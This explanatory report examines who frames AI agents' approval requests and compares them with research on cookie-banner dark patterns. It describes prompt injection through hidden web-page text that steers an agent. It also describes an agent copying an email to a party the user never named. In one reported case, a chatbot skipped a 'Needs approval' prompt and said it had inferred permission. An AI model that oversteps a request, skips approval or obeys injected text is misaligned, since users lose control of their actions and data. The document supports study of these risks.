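# Who controls how an AI agent's request for user approval is framed

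## The parts of an approval request and who writes them

An AI agent, as *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines it, is any system that joins a language model to ordinary software so that it can call external tools. A tool is a single operation, such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email. The model picks the tool and writes the values to pass to it. The host application, the program the user has open, then carries out the call and returns the result to the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Microsoft 365 Copilot are both host applications.

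Before some calls run, the host application shows the user an approval request, which is a message asking for permission. If the user agrees, the call runs.

One reason for an agent to ask for approval is that the model can misread an instruction, and a sent email can't be recalled by the time anyone notices. The other is that agents read text from strangers. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*, a page in the manual for Amazon's agent-building service Bedrock, warns that if the data a tool returns includes instructions to take an unintended action, the agent "will go ahead and comply". Amazon recommends asking the user first.

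The host application's own code has to make the agent stop for approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop. Her instruction was just more text for the model to read. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the host application enforces the permission rules, so an instruction in the conversation can change what the model attempts but not what the program allows.

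Yan describes three usual arrangements: the user approves each action as it comes up, a model reviews actions in the user's place, or the user sets rules in advance. Products mix these arrangements. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user decides on most edits, commands and network access. In its auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise sessions start in Manual. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, requests from its coding agent, Codex, go to the user unless someone changes a setting to send them to a reviewer agent. Rules don't always replace user approval, because a rule can be "allow", "never" or "ask", and an "ask" rule returns each decision to the user.

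### What a request contains

Claude Code's prompt for a shell command shows most of the parts on one screen. From top to bottom, it has the title "Bash command", a tip about auto mode, a description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and the line "This command requires ...". It then shows a question and four options: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to auto mode; no.

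Three of the four options approve the request, but they differ widely in how much they allow. "Yes" allows one command. "Don't ask again" saves a rule that applies in every later session in that code repository. The auto mode option ends most prompts for the session. Anthropic limits the saved rules by having Claude Code offer "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow.

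Two other parts are harder to see on the screen. Someone decided that this command needed approval, although Claude Code runs `ls` and `cat` without it. Someone also decided that the request would cover one command rather than a whole plan. Claude Code also has a plan prompt, where a single "Yes, and use auto mode" approves the plan and has the classifier review what follows.

An approval request therefore has seven parts, and five kinds of author can affect them. Where one company supplies the agent-building service and another builds the agent, as on Bedrock, the builder is in the "host vendor" column below.

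| Part | Host vendor | Model | Tool developer | User, through earlier rules | Web page the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to ask | Modes and built-in policy | Which action to attempt; whether to raise a question | Labels such as "read-only" or "destructive" | Allow, ask and deny rules | Indirectly, by changing what the model attempts |
| Unit of action | Single command, file edit or whole plan | How it splits the work into calls | How much one tool does | How wide a rule is | Indirectly, through the model |
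| Description | Template; display of the raw call | Its own summary | Tool name, description, confirmation card | None | Phrases the model repeats |
| Stated reason | Fixed lines such as "This command requires approval" | A sentence of justification | Message sent with a form | Rationale attached to a rule | A pretext the model repeats |
| Options and labels | Buttons and their wording | Choices in a clarifying question | Choices in a form | None | Phrases the model repeats |
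| Default | Preselected button; result of no answer | Values it proposes | Prefilled values in a form | Saved starting mode | Indirectly, through proposed values |
| How long a "yes" lasts | Once, for the session, or as a saved rule | None, if the host application enforces the rules | In some products, whether "always allow" appears | Until the user removes the rule | None |

The host vendor can contribute to every part of an approval request. On Bedrock, the agent's builder chooses which actions need confirmation, and the user can answer CONFIRM or DENY. Vendors also decide what happens when a request gets no answer. In Anthropic's sample code for developers who build their own host applications, any answer other than "y" counts as a refusal. In Codex, the action does not run if an automatic review times out.

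The model writes the largest share of a request when the agent has a question of its own. When Claude asks clarifying questions, the model writes each question and two to four options for it. The host application's developer displays them but cannot add any. The format is meant for choosing between approaches, but a multiple-choice question could also work as a request for permission.

### How tool developers get a say

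The tool developer is the author users are least likely to think of. Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a "server" offers tools and a "client" inside the host application calls them. The developer writes each tool's name and description, and Yan points out that no central authority checks that these fully describe what the tool does.

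Developers can also attach hints about a tool's behaviour. In the most common use, according to a blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, a client may skip confirmation for a tool with the read-only hint and show a warning for one with the destructive hint. Tools without hints count as potentially destructive. A server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files, so Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification, requires clients to distrust these hints unless they trust the server.

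Codex always asks the user for approval if a tool carries the destructive hint, even if the tool also carries the read-only hint. This is the cautious choice, because trusting a false read-only hint could lose the user's files, while a false destructive hint only adds a click.

Copilot gives the developer more control. The first time Copilot uses a plugin, it asks the user to allow the connection, and after that it asks before operations that send data. But the plugin's developer can turn off those later prompts for a given tool by setting the read-only hint. For plugins built on ordinary web interfaces, the developer can do the same with a different property. In an earlier version, that property controlled whether the user saw an "always allow" option.

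The developer can also write the confirmation card. Microsoft's own example is a function that returns the names of budgets and the funds available in them. The card's title is "Search budgets" and its body is "Do you want to allow searching for budgets?" The example is harmless and the omission wasn't deliberate, but a single rewording removed the available funds, the most sensitive item, from the request.

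MCP goes further with elicitation, a feature that lets the server show the user its own form. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) has the server supply the message, field titles, choices and any default values, and recommends that clients that support defaults fill them in beforehand. The client must show which server sent the request and offer clear ways to decline or cancel. Elicitation is meant for collecting information, but the format includes a yes/no field with a default, so a server could send a consent form with "yes" already filled in. The specification suggests that the server might send the request again later if the user closes the form without answering.

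Web pages can't write on the screen directly. Their route is the model, which can repeat their wording in a description or a reason.

### One email written as three requests

Suppose a tenant asks an AI agent to send a signed lease back to the landlord. The agent prepares an email with the lease attached and also copies in the firm that handles the rental, though the tenant did not ask it to. An action that goes beyond the request in this way is overreach.

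Here is the request as a bare tool call, in roughly the form MCP uses:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "j.okafor@example.com",
    "cc": "office@example.org",
    "subject": "Signed lease",
    "body": "Please find the signed lease attached.",
    "attachments": ["lease_final_signed.pdf"]
  }
}
```

Everything the tool will receive is there, including the second address, but none of it is explained. The tenant has to know that "cc" sends a copy, recognise `office@example.org`, and remember that page three of the PDF contains a bank account number. Nothing shows that the agent added the copy without being asked.

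The model's own summary might be:

> Your lease is ready to go! Shall I send it to your landlord now, so that you can keep your move-in date?

This is much easier to read and may be entirely true, but it leaves out the letting agent, both addresses and the contents of the file. It also gives a reason, the move-in date, that the tenant can't check from the request and that makes refusing seem risky.

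A statement of consequences might be:

> This will email your signed lease to your landlord (j.okafor@example.com) and the letting agent (office@example.org). Both will receive the bank details on page three. You asked to send it only to your landlord. You cannot recall the email once it is sent.

The tenant can now see the overreach, but this version no longer includes the text of the email or any reason for the copy. There might be a good reason, such as the landlord having asked for it in their last message. This version also leaves out whether returning the signed lease commits the tenant to a year's rent.

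Consequences are harder to produce, too. The bare call already exists, but something has to work out that page three of the PDF contains bank details. Yan built a system that sorts tools into plain-language consequences, using a language model that reads each tool's name, description and input format. It doesn't read the values in a particular call, so it could label `send_email` as sending information but couldn't identify what was in the PDF. It also made mistakes in labelling tools. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each category of action, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. A host application can avoid the model's wording by using trusted code to compose the request from the pending call (trusted rendering), but that code can only state facts available to it.

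### Terms for the ways a request can steer

The email is the same in all three versions of the lease request. The versions differ in *framing*, which is how a choice is presented through words, order, emphasis and omissions, rather than what is being chosen.

A *default* is what happens if the user makes no active choice, or the option that is preselected. If the tenant ignores the request and the email stays unsent, the default is refusal. *Granularity* is how much a single approval covers, such as this one email or all email to the landlord for the rest of the session.

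A *nudge* is a change in presentation that shifts choices without removing options or significantly changing the effort or money they take. Listing "send to the landlord only" above "send to both" would be a nudge, and probably a helpful one. A *dark pattern* is an interface design that steers people towards a choice that serves the designer's interests and goes against their own. A familiar example is a subscription page with a large "Keep my plan" button and a cancellation link in small grey type.

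*Prompt injection* is text that someone puts in content an AI agent reads, to change what the agent does. In the lease example, the letting agent's website might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, telling AI assistants to copy all correspondence to the office. The copy would then look like the AI agent's idea even though it came from the website. The attack is possible because, as the Model Context Protocol post explains, language models can't reliably distinguish a user's instructions from ones that an attacker has put in a web page or an email.

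### The cookie banner as a comparison

Agents that ask for approval are recent, and researchers have studied other kinds of consent request for far longer. A similar request is the cookie banner, which asks to store small files on a website visitor's device, often to track the visitor for advertising. Cookie banners and agents' approval requests both appear repeatedly, interrupt what people are trying to do, and can be dismissed with one click. Both therefore encourage habituation, the fall in attention to a prompt as it is repeated. Michael and Roesner warn of the same fatigue among users of commercial agents, since people who face too many prompts tend to ignore warnings or grant more than they should.

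The website's owner wants the "yes" for its own benefit, whereas an agent is supposed to serve the user and has no advertising to sell based on a lease. How far this difference holds depends on who wrote the agent's request. A plugin developer who writes the confirmation card for calls to their own service is in about the same position as the website's owner, because the developer wants the data and also words the question.

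A banner is also much the same for every visitor, so an outsider can load the page and inspect it, whereas a model may word each request differently. Refusing an agent's request is more inconvenient than refusing cookies. Someone who rejects tracking cookies can usually still read the page, while a tenant who refuses the email still has to send the lease. That inconvenience alone could make people approve more of an agent's requests than a cookie study would predict, whatever the wording.

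## What inspections of cookie banners and commercial agents found

Researchers have written programs that load thousands of websites and record which buttons each cookie banner has, which boxes are already ticked and how many clicks it takes to refuse. They inspect AI agents by hand, opening each product, changing its permission settings and watching what the agent does. These studies can show how common a design is, but not whether it changes anyone's answer, because nobody in them is making a real choice.

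### What the cookie scans counted

EU law provides the standard for judging what the cookie scans found. The ePrivacy Directive requires websites to get consent before storing cookies they don't strictly need. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Many websites get their banner from a consent management platform, a company that supplies the banner software and lets the website's owner adjust it.

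*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) reports a September 2019 scan of the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK for cookie banners from the five most common consent platforms. The scan produced usable data from 680 sites, which were checked against three conditions. Consent had to come from a clear act, such as clicking a button. Refusing everything had to take the same number of clicks as accepting everything. No optional box could be ticked in advance. Only 80 sites, or 11.8%, met all three conditions.

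Half of the sites had no "reject all" button, and only 12.6% made it as easy to reach as "accept all". On 56.2%, optional boxes were already ticked. Almost a third treated actions other than a deliberate "yes" as consent, such as scrolling, closing the banner or just visiting the site. Where sites described the outside companies that would receive data, the descriptions averaged 7,985 words, or about 32 minutes of reading.

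The 11.8% is an upper limit, because the program didn't check the size and colour of buttons or whether the text was clear. Four of the five platforms had at least some customers whose banners passed, so their software allowed a compliant banner, but Nouwens and colleagues couldn't tell whether site owners had chosen the bad settings themselves or the platforms had encouraged them. They ran a separate field experiment to measure how the designs affected people's answers.

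Visitors can't see what a website records when they click a button on its cookie banner. In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019) examined these records on websites that use the Transparency and Consent Framework, an advertising industry scheme that stores each visitor's answer in a standard code advertisers can read. Among 28,257 European websites, they found 1,426 with banners under the scheme. On 141 of these, about 10%, the code contained a "yes" before the visitor clicked anything.

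The researchers then tested 560 of the sites semi-automatically, with a person refusing consent wherever the banner allowed it. Thirty-eight sites offered no way to refuse. Of the 508 where refusing was possible, 236 had options already selected and 27 recorded consent to every purpose after the person had refused. Overall, 304 of the 560 sites (54%) had at least one suspected violation. This count is fairly conservative because when two testers got different results for a site, the researchers kept the result with fewer violations.

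Both studies covered only certain brands of banner. For *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024) trained language models to recognise buttons and stated purposes in any brand of banner, in 11 languages. They started with 97,090 websites popular in 15 countries. Their crawler tried each available response (accept, reject, close, save the default settings, do nothing) and then checked which cookies the site had stored. Of the 85,443 websites it crawled successfully, 72.2% had at least one potential violation.

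Each check applied to a different set of sites. "Tracking cookies" in the table means cookies for analytics or advertising.

| What the website did | Websites checked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stored tracking cookies without showing a banner | 64,828 | 32.0% |
| Offered an accept button but no reject button | 33,431 | 56.7% |
| Stored tracking cookies after the visitor clicked "reject" | 16,231 | 65.4% |
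| Stored tracking cookies before the visitor clicked anything | 48,843 | 73.4% |
| Stored tracking cookies after the visitor closed the banner | 4,974 | 77.5% |
| Stored tracking cookies without first stating a tracking purpose | 48,843 | 26.1% |

Bouhoula and colleagues counted visual steering separately from violations. On about 68% of the 16,122 banners with both a positive and a negative option on the first screen, the two buttons had different colours or the negative one had smaller or lighter text. The researchers assumed that such differences favour acceptance, since a program can't determine which button a person would find more attractive.

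Nearly two-thirds of the sites that offered a "reject" button kept tracking people who used it. The most popular sites were more likely to have the button and also more likely to ignore it. Among each country's top thousand sites, 70% ignored it, compared with 57% in the least popular group. The true figures are probably higher because, in a check of 500 websites, the crawler missed more than a third of the real cases of ignored rejections. About 91% of the cases it did report were correct.

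Matte and colleagues found that only 5% of sites overrode a refusal. Bouhoula and colleagues tested sites in the same advertising scheme and found 82%. The studies are several years apart, but most of the gap is probably due to what they measured. Matte and colleagues read the stored answer, while Bouhoula and colleagues looked at the cookies. A website can record a "no" correctly and track the visitor anyway, so an inspection that checks only the screen or the saved answer can miss the tracking.

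### Whether the rules changed the banners

In October 2019, a few days after Matte and colleagues finished their scan, the EU's Court of Justice held in the Planet49 case that consent is invalid if the user has to untick a box to refuse. The ruling settled the law on defaults, but websites did not necessarily follow it.

On 31 December 2021 the French data protection regulator, CNIL, fined Google €150 million because its cookie banner let people accept at once but made them go into the settings to refuse. It also fined Meta for the same fault. A taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, also considered a banner without a reject button a breach, and added that doing nothing can't count as consent.

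Regulators did not all agree. The Italian authority says in its guidance that a visitor's first action on a website should be for giving consent, never for refusing it.

Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, tested whether reject buttons then spread. They replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.94% to 30.66%. More than two-thirds of these sites still lacked a detectable choice between the two after six years.

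The timing in France suggests that the fines led sites to add a reject option. In March 2022, 16% more French sites had one, and another 22% added one by September. Dimova and colleagues saw no similar increase after CNIL published its recommendation on cookies in January 2020, or when the grace period for following it ended in March 2021. But these percentages are based on only 81 French sites, and one of the paper's authors also works at CNIL, which has an interest in whether the fines worked.

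Across countries, reject buttons were more closely correlated with whether the regulator had published guidance (0.62) than with how many cases it had brought (0.42). Denmark, where the researchers recorded 15 cases and no fines, had the highest share of reject buttons in 2024, at 61%. Countries that publish guidance may already care more about privacy, so neither correlation shows what caused the change.

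Dimova and colleagues conclude that website owners made most of the changes to cookie banners. Reject buttons spread at a similar pace on sites that used a consent management platform and on sites that wrote their own banners. None of the large platforms moved all its customers to compliant designs, even after the French fines. In May 2021 the privacy group noyb wrote to the owners of 500 websites that used one platform, OneTrust, to complain about their banners. In response, the owners of 42% of the sites had fixed the faults by August by changing their settings.

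The platform's default design could still have a large effect. In 2024, 55% of sites using Cookiebot had a reject option, compared with 13% of those using Cookies Consent, though part of this difference may arise because privacy-minded owners prefer certain platforms.

The archive replays captured only about half of the banners that people found by hand. The comparisons between countries and platforms counted a reject option on any screen of the banner, including screens after the first. The study did not test whether clicking that option stopped the tracking.

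### Moving the question from the website to the browser

The European Commission has proposed letting people set a consent preference in software such as the browser, instead of in each website's banner. The proposal was included as Article 88b of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The browser would pass the preference to each website, so the browser's maker, rather than the website, would design the question and its default.

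The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, removed the article on 18 June 2026, according to *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026). Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, attributes the removal to intensive lobbying and names Germany and Google among those who wanted to keep banners. Nineteen groups have asked the EU to restore the article.

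On 21 October the Council agreed its position for the negotiations. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the text puts no obligation on browsers. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports that the Council would make websites wait four months after a refusal before asking again. The Council would also drop the consent requirement for some advertising cookies, such as those that limit how often a person sees the same ad.

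None of this is law yet. Under the Council's version, people would see fewer banners, but websites would still write the question. Browser makers would write it only if Parliament restored the signal to the final text. Even then, the author might not be neutral, since Google makes the most widely used browser and also sells advertising.

### What researchers found in commercial agents

Nobody has scanned agents on anything like this scale. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while they run.

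Michael and Roesner looked at a smaller number more closely. They first classified 21 proposed permission systems, most of them from academic papers, by how users state what they want, how the system turns that into rules and what enforces the rules. Five give users no way to state a policy and instead have a model predict one from the user's request or other context. Only three ask the user to judge actions as they come up, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

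Four of the five commercial products the researchers tested in late May and early June 2026 relied at least partly on asking the user. These were the Claude chatbot, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex and ChatGPT in its ordinary chat mode. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, did not. The researchers used fresh accounts, granted a few permissions and gave each agent tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under every available setting, then withdrew the permission and tried again.

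#### "Needs approval" without a request

In the Claude chatbot, a user can set a permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but Claude created a draft without asking. The call appeared in the browser's log with the label `approvalRequired: false`. When they asked Claude why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July 2026.

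The researchers conclude that under this setting a language model sometimes approves actions in the user's place without telling the user. The log entry is good evidence that the software skipped the request for approval, but weaker evidence of why, because a model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong and the researchers couldn't see the code. The action was also fairly harmless, since they had asked for an email and a draft has no effect until someone sends it.

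The setting was still misleading, because someone who picks "Needs approval" will reasonably expect to be asked every time, and may assume that the agent has done nothing if no question appears. Michael and Roesner found no way to turn the behaviour off except by removing access to the tool. In Codex, the user has to switch the reviewer agent on, but it then covers every tool in the session, so a user can't let it approve file edits while still approving emails themselves.

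#### Permission that outlasted the task

Claude Cowork asks for permission before actions such as deleting files in a folder. A warning in the request suggested that the permission would end when the user began a new task. In the test, new sessions did start without the permission, but the old session stayed in the app's history and kept it. If the user reopened that session, the agent could delete files again.

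The researchers found no way to withdraw the permission within the app. As far as they could determine, the user had to restrict the app through the operating system, where possible, or uninstall it. Even a user who read the request carefully would therefore have misunderstood how long the permission lasted. This fault is easy to miss when looking at the screen only once, but the researchers caught it because their procedure included withdrawing each permission and trying the task again.

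#### A browser agent with nothing to set

ChatGPT's agent mode lets the model control a browser that runs on a remote computer. Michael and Roesner found no permission settings for that browser and no way for users to approve or refuse the agent's actions in it. The agent opened Gmail without needing permission, although ChatGPT needed permission to use Gmail in its ordinary chat mode.

Chat mode had the opposite problem. It asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance. OpenAI's product could therefore ask about everything or nothing, depending on the mode. In both modes OpenAI decided when to ask, and the user could only switch modes.

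#### How far the agent findings reach

The vendor made the decisive choice in each of these cases. That is partly because the researchers tested the products' own settings and didn't set up a dishonest tool or a malicious web page. They covered only two companies, so their results can't show how common these faults are across the market. No ordinary users took part in the walkthroughs, so we can't tell how many people would have refused the draft or noticed the lasting file permission.

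The findings may also become outdated quickly. Dimova and colleagues could revisit a website as it was in 2018, but outsiders have no similar way to rerun the June version of Claude. Vendors change even basic settings, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's starting mode. The "Needs approval" result therefore describes the chatbot in June and July 2026, and anyone relying on that setting now would need to test it again.

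Zhang and Wang's *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization* (2026), a survey of 18 commercial web agents, suggests that these problems extend beyond the five products. Michael and Roesner report that it found permissions that were too coarse, options for withdrawing them that were deceptive or missing, and a gap between what users agree to during a task and the broader access the system receives. For example, an agent might ask to read one email when the user's account connection already lets it read the whole mailbox, so refusing the request would not remove its access.

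## Experiments on cookie banners: wording, defaults and granularity

Researchers test whether missing reject buttons and pre-ticked boxes change people's answers by randomly assigning people to see different versions of a banner and counting their clicks. If the versions differ in only one feature, any difference in clicks is due to that feature or to chance.

Because many visitors ignore cookie banners, a banner can have a high acceptance rate among people who clicked something and a low one among everyone who saw it. An agent's approval request usually pauses the task until the user answers, so the rate among people who clicked is the closer comparison.

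### Boxes ticked in advance

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) ran the largest experiment, reported in *(Un)informed Consent*. Between November 2018 and March 2019, they varied the cookie notice on a working German-language e-commerce site and recorded what 82,890 visitors did. The visitors had not signed up for a study, so they had no reason to treat the notice more carefully than usual.

The researchers first tested position, showing 14,135 visitors a simple accept-or-decline notice in different parts of the screen. When the notice was in the bottom left corner, 37.1% of visitors responded to it, compared with 2.9% when it was a thin bar across the top. The corner notice probably covered the text people had come to read, so they clicked to get rid of it.

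The next experiment tested defaults and showed each of nine notices to about 4,000 visitors. Two of the notices listed the purposes of the cookies, such as analytics and marketing, with a box beside each and a button to submit the answer. One started with every box ticked, and the other with only the box for necessary cookies ticked. Among visitors who either accepted everything or refused everything, 83.55% accepted when every box started ticked, compared with 0.16% (two of 1,239) when only the necessary one did.

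These percentages leave out everyone who ignored the notice and the few who chose only some purposes. Among all visitors who saw the notice, a little under 30% accepted when the boxes were pre-ticked, and still almost none did when they weren't. The gap is large either way, but it is weak evidence of how many people wanted cookies, because most people who answered just pressed the submit button without changing the boxes, which gave consent in one version and refused it in the other.

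The site may have been unusual, since about 85% of its visitors normally left within ten seconds and it had no user accounts. Utz and colleagues therefore compared their results with about three million records from Cookiebot, a consent platform, covering 2,000 websites. On those sites, 98.84% accepted when the boxes started ticked and 5.59% when they started unticked. The website owners had chosen their own settings, so this wasn't an experiment, but the pattern was the same.

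### A "no" that takes an extra click

Nouwens and colleagues followed their scan of UK websites with an experiment on 40 people in the United States. The participants installed a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the websites they visited during their normal browsing for four days to three weeks. Each person saw all eight pop-up designs at least four times.

When the researchers removed "reject all" from the first screen, so that users had to open a second one to refuse, acceptance rose by 22.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14.9 to 29.0) for a pop-up that blocked the page and by 23.1 points for a banner that left the page usable. The printed interval for the banner, 16.3 to 23.0, doesn't contain the estimate, and its upper end is probably a misprint for about 30.

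The extra click matters so much because in 93.1% of cases people never went beyond the first screen. Whether the banner blocked the page had no detectable effect on how many people accepted, although people ignored the non-blocking banner 106 times and the blocking one only 28 times.

The sample was small, with only forty people, mostly young and university-educated and recruited largely through a computer science department's mailing list. The researchers also excluded eight others who said that being in a study had affected their answers. The forty participants should be better than most people at finding a hidden option, so the effect on the general public could be larger.

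*The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024) reports a much bigger experiment from France, which tested six banner designs on 3,947 people. CNIL, the French regulator, wanted evidence it could use in decisions about banners. The participants, who thought they were doing market research, visited three invented online shops to look up product facts and had to answer a cookie banner on each one. Each participant's first two shops used the same design, and the third showed everyone a neutral banner with two identical buttons.

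| Design on the first two websites | Refused or customised on the first website | Refused or customised on the third website (neutral banner) |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical buttons | 17% | 19% |
| "Decline" only on a second screen | 4% | 10% |
| "Accept" highlighted | 18% | No clear change |
| "Decline" highlighted | 34% | 30% |
| Traffic-light colours and symbols | 38% | 27% |
| Button labels that mention tracking | 47% | 36% |

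Moving "decline" to a second screen cut refusals from 17% to 4%. That is a smaller drop in percentage points than Nouwens and colleagues found, but refusals could have fallen by at most 17 points. The experiment's main weakness is its setting, because people paid to look up the battery life of a speaker have little at stake in the privacy policy of a shop they will never use again.

### An experiment where dark patterns seemed to do nothing

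In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) asked 228 people in the UK for their first impressions of eight invented news websites. Each site had a consent request with a different combination of three features: "Agree" already selected, "Agree" coloured blue, and "Do Not Agree" hidden behind "Manage options". None of the features had a clear effect. People agreed 93.8% of the time, and only 4% of participants changed their answer from one site to another.

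Defaults may still matter despite this result, because when nearly everyone agrees to a plain banner, a manipulative one can't raise agreement much. The estimates were also very uncertain. For the hidden refusal, the data were consistent with anything from a halving of the odds of agreeing to an eighteenfold increase.

The researchers then reversed the designs and repeated the experiment with 255 people. "Do Not Agree" was preselected or coloured, and "Agree" was hidden behind "Manage options". Agreement fell to 53.2%. Preselecting the refusal doubled the odds that people would refuse, and hiding "Agree" multiplied them by about two and a half. So defaults and extra clicks did affect these people's choices when the designs favoured refusal, which left more room for an effect.

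Each participant saw all eight requests, so an answer to one may have influenced the next. "Agree" was also closer to the "Continue" button in both experiments, which could have led slightly more participants to choose it.

### Highlighted buttons

The evidence that colour affects acceptance is much weaker than the evidence for ticked boxes or missing buttons. Bielova and colleagues report that on the German site, about 79% accepted when the "Accept" button stood out and 72% when the two buttons looked alike, but they note that nobody tested whether the difference was statistically significant. In their own experiment, highlighting "Accept" made no significant difference. Half of the people who accepted said they did so out of habit, and a brighter button can't do much to increase acceptance among people who already accept without thinking.

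The effect of highlighting "Decline" is harder to judge. It doubled refusals in France, from 17% to 34%. Berens, Dietmann and colleagues (2022), in *Cookie Disclaimers*, found no significant effect, but with only about 100 people per banner they could have missed one. Graßl and colleagues also found no effect, and their estimate was precise enough to rule out one anywhere near as large as the French one. In their design people had to select an option and then press "Continue", so clicking a coloured option didn't immediately close the banner. That may explain why the results differ, but nobody has tested it.

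### Answers that carry over to the next banner

The last column of the table from the French experiment shows how often people refused the same neutral banner, depending on which banners they had seen before. People who had previously found "decline" only on a second screen refused the neutral banner 10% of the time, compared with 19% for those who had seen only neutral banners and 36% for those who had seen the labels about tracking.

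So a person's answer to a banner depends partly on the banners they saw before it. But the effect was already fading by the third website, and the experiment took participants about seven minutes on average. Bielova and colleagues acknowledge that they probably measured the effect at its strongest, and they did not check whether it lasted until the next day.

Graßl and colleagues suspect that the same process happened over a longer period. Their participants had spent years clicking "agree" on real websites, many of which they couldn't enter otherwise, and they seem to have carried the habit into the experiment.

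### One "yes" or several

The experiments on granularity look contradictory at first. Offering people separate choices lowered consent in some designs and raised it in others.

Nouwens and colleagues tested adding detail to a first screen that had only "accept all" and "reject all". A list of purposes lowered the share of people clicking "accept all" by 8.8 percentage points, a list of companies lowered it by 20.0, and both lists together lowered it by 11.9. All the switches beside the purposes and companies were off by default.

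People rarely used those switches. Across the study, only 17 of 1,280 answers picked out particular purposes or companies, and people ignored the scrollable lists about two-thirds of the time. The lists must therefore have worked mainly by making people reject everything or submit the form with everything off. The company names may have put people off, since the researchers took them from real websites but deliberately chose some that looked foreign or like gibberish. A list of familiar firms might have had less effect. The study had 40 participants, too few to say much about why two lists had less effect than one.

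Utz and colleagues replaced the accept and decline buttons with a list of checkboxes and a single submit button. Among visitors who made a clear choice, about 72% accepted with the two plain buttons, almost none with a list of unticked boxes, and 84% with an equally detailed list of boxes that were already ticked.

The number of clicks each choice takes explains most of this. Suppose a banner lists five optional purposes and has one submit button. If the boxes start empty, consenting to everything takes six clicks and refusing takes one. If they start ticked, the counts are reversed. Adding an "accept all" button lets people consent to everything in one click, whatever state the boxes are in, and most people will then use either that button or "reject all". The list can then influence them only if they notice something in it.

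The increase from 72% to 84% counts only visitors who responded to the notice, and the two-button notice got more responses than any other type, up to 55% of visitors on phones. If about 72% of those accepted, roughly 40% of all phone visitors consented, while the list with ticked boxes got full consent from about 30%. A website owner who wanted as much consent as possible would have done better with two buttons. For a request that people can't ignore, the ticked list would probably have got more consent.

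Few visitors changed individual boxes, whether the boxes started empty or ticked. When they started empty, between 1% and 4% of visitors allowed at least one purpose or company. When they started ticked, 6.9% unticked at least one purpose and 10.0% unticked at least one company.

In both experiments by Graßl and colleagues, people reported feeling slightly more control over their data when one of the two answers was hidden behind "Manage options", even though this made that answer harder to reach. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suspect that the phrase gave a false impression of control.

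### What the buttons say

Rewording the buttons had the largest effect in the French experiment. When the buttons read "Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked", 47% of people refused or customised, compared with 17% for "Accept all" and "Decline all". People who saw the tracking wording also took longer to answer (5.7 seconds instead of 4.1), and more of them were satisfied with their choice (64% instead of 54%).

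In *Okay whatever*, Habib, Li and colleagues (2022) tested 12 consent designs with 1,109 people on a prototype shopping site. Replacing "accept" and "decline" with more specific labels, including one for "necessary" cookies only, had no significant effect on people's choices. The wording of the decline button had no significant effect in tests by Berens and colleagues either.

Utz and colleagues also tested wording, on 32,225 visitors. Some notices said that the website "uses cookies" and others that it "collects your data". Slightly more people answered when the notice mentioned cookies, but consent barely changed. However, the notices in this test used the list with empty boxes, where almost nobody accepts anything. Even very alarming wording couldn't have lowered consent much further, so the result is weak evidence about whether wording matters on an ordinary banner.

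The labels that failed were mostly new names for the same choice. "Accept to be tracked" may have worked because people could see the consequence of accepting where they were about to click, which fits with how little they read elsewhere on a banner. But "tracked" is also an unpleasant word, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the information from that of the tone. People who saw these labels were less likely to think that the banner presented the choices with their interests in mind, which suggests that some of them noticed they were being steered.

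### Gains and losses

Wording can also present the same choice as a gain or a loss. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. A warning about what users would lose by refusing should therefore persuade more of them to accept than a promise of what they would gain by accepting.

Ma and Birrell (2022), in *Prospective Consent*, tested this on 1,557 people in the United States who had clicked on a Google advertisement for a news site. Visitors could browse the site and ignore the banner. All five banners had the same main text, with one button to accept cookies and another to deny them. The neutral version had plain labels, and the other four added a reason to one of the two buttons.

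| Reason added | Button it appeared on | Visitors who clicked "deny" |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting improves your experience | Accept | 7.8% |
| Denying degrades your experience | Deny | 2.6% |
| Denying stops the site from selling your information | Deny | 2.3% |
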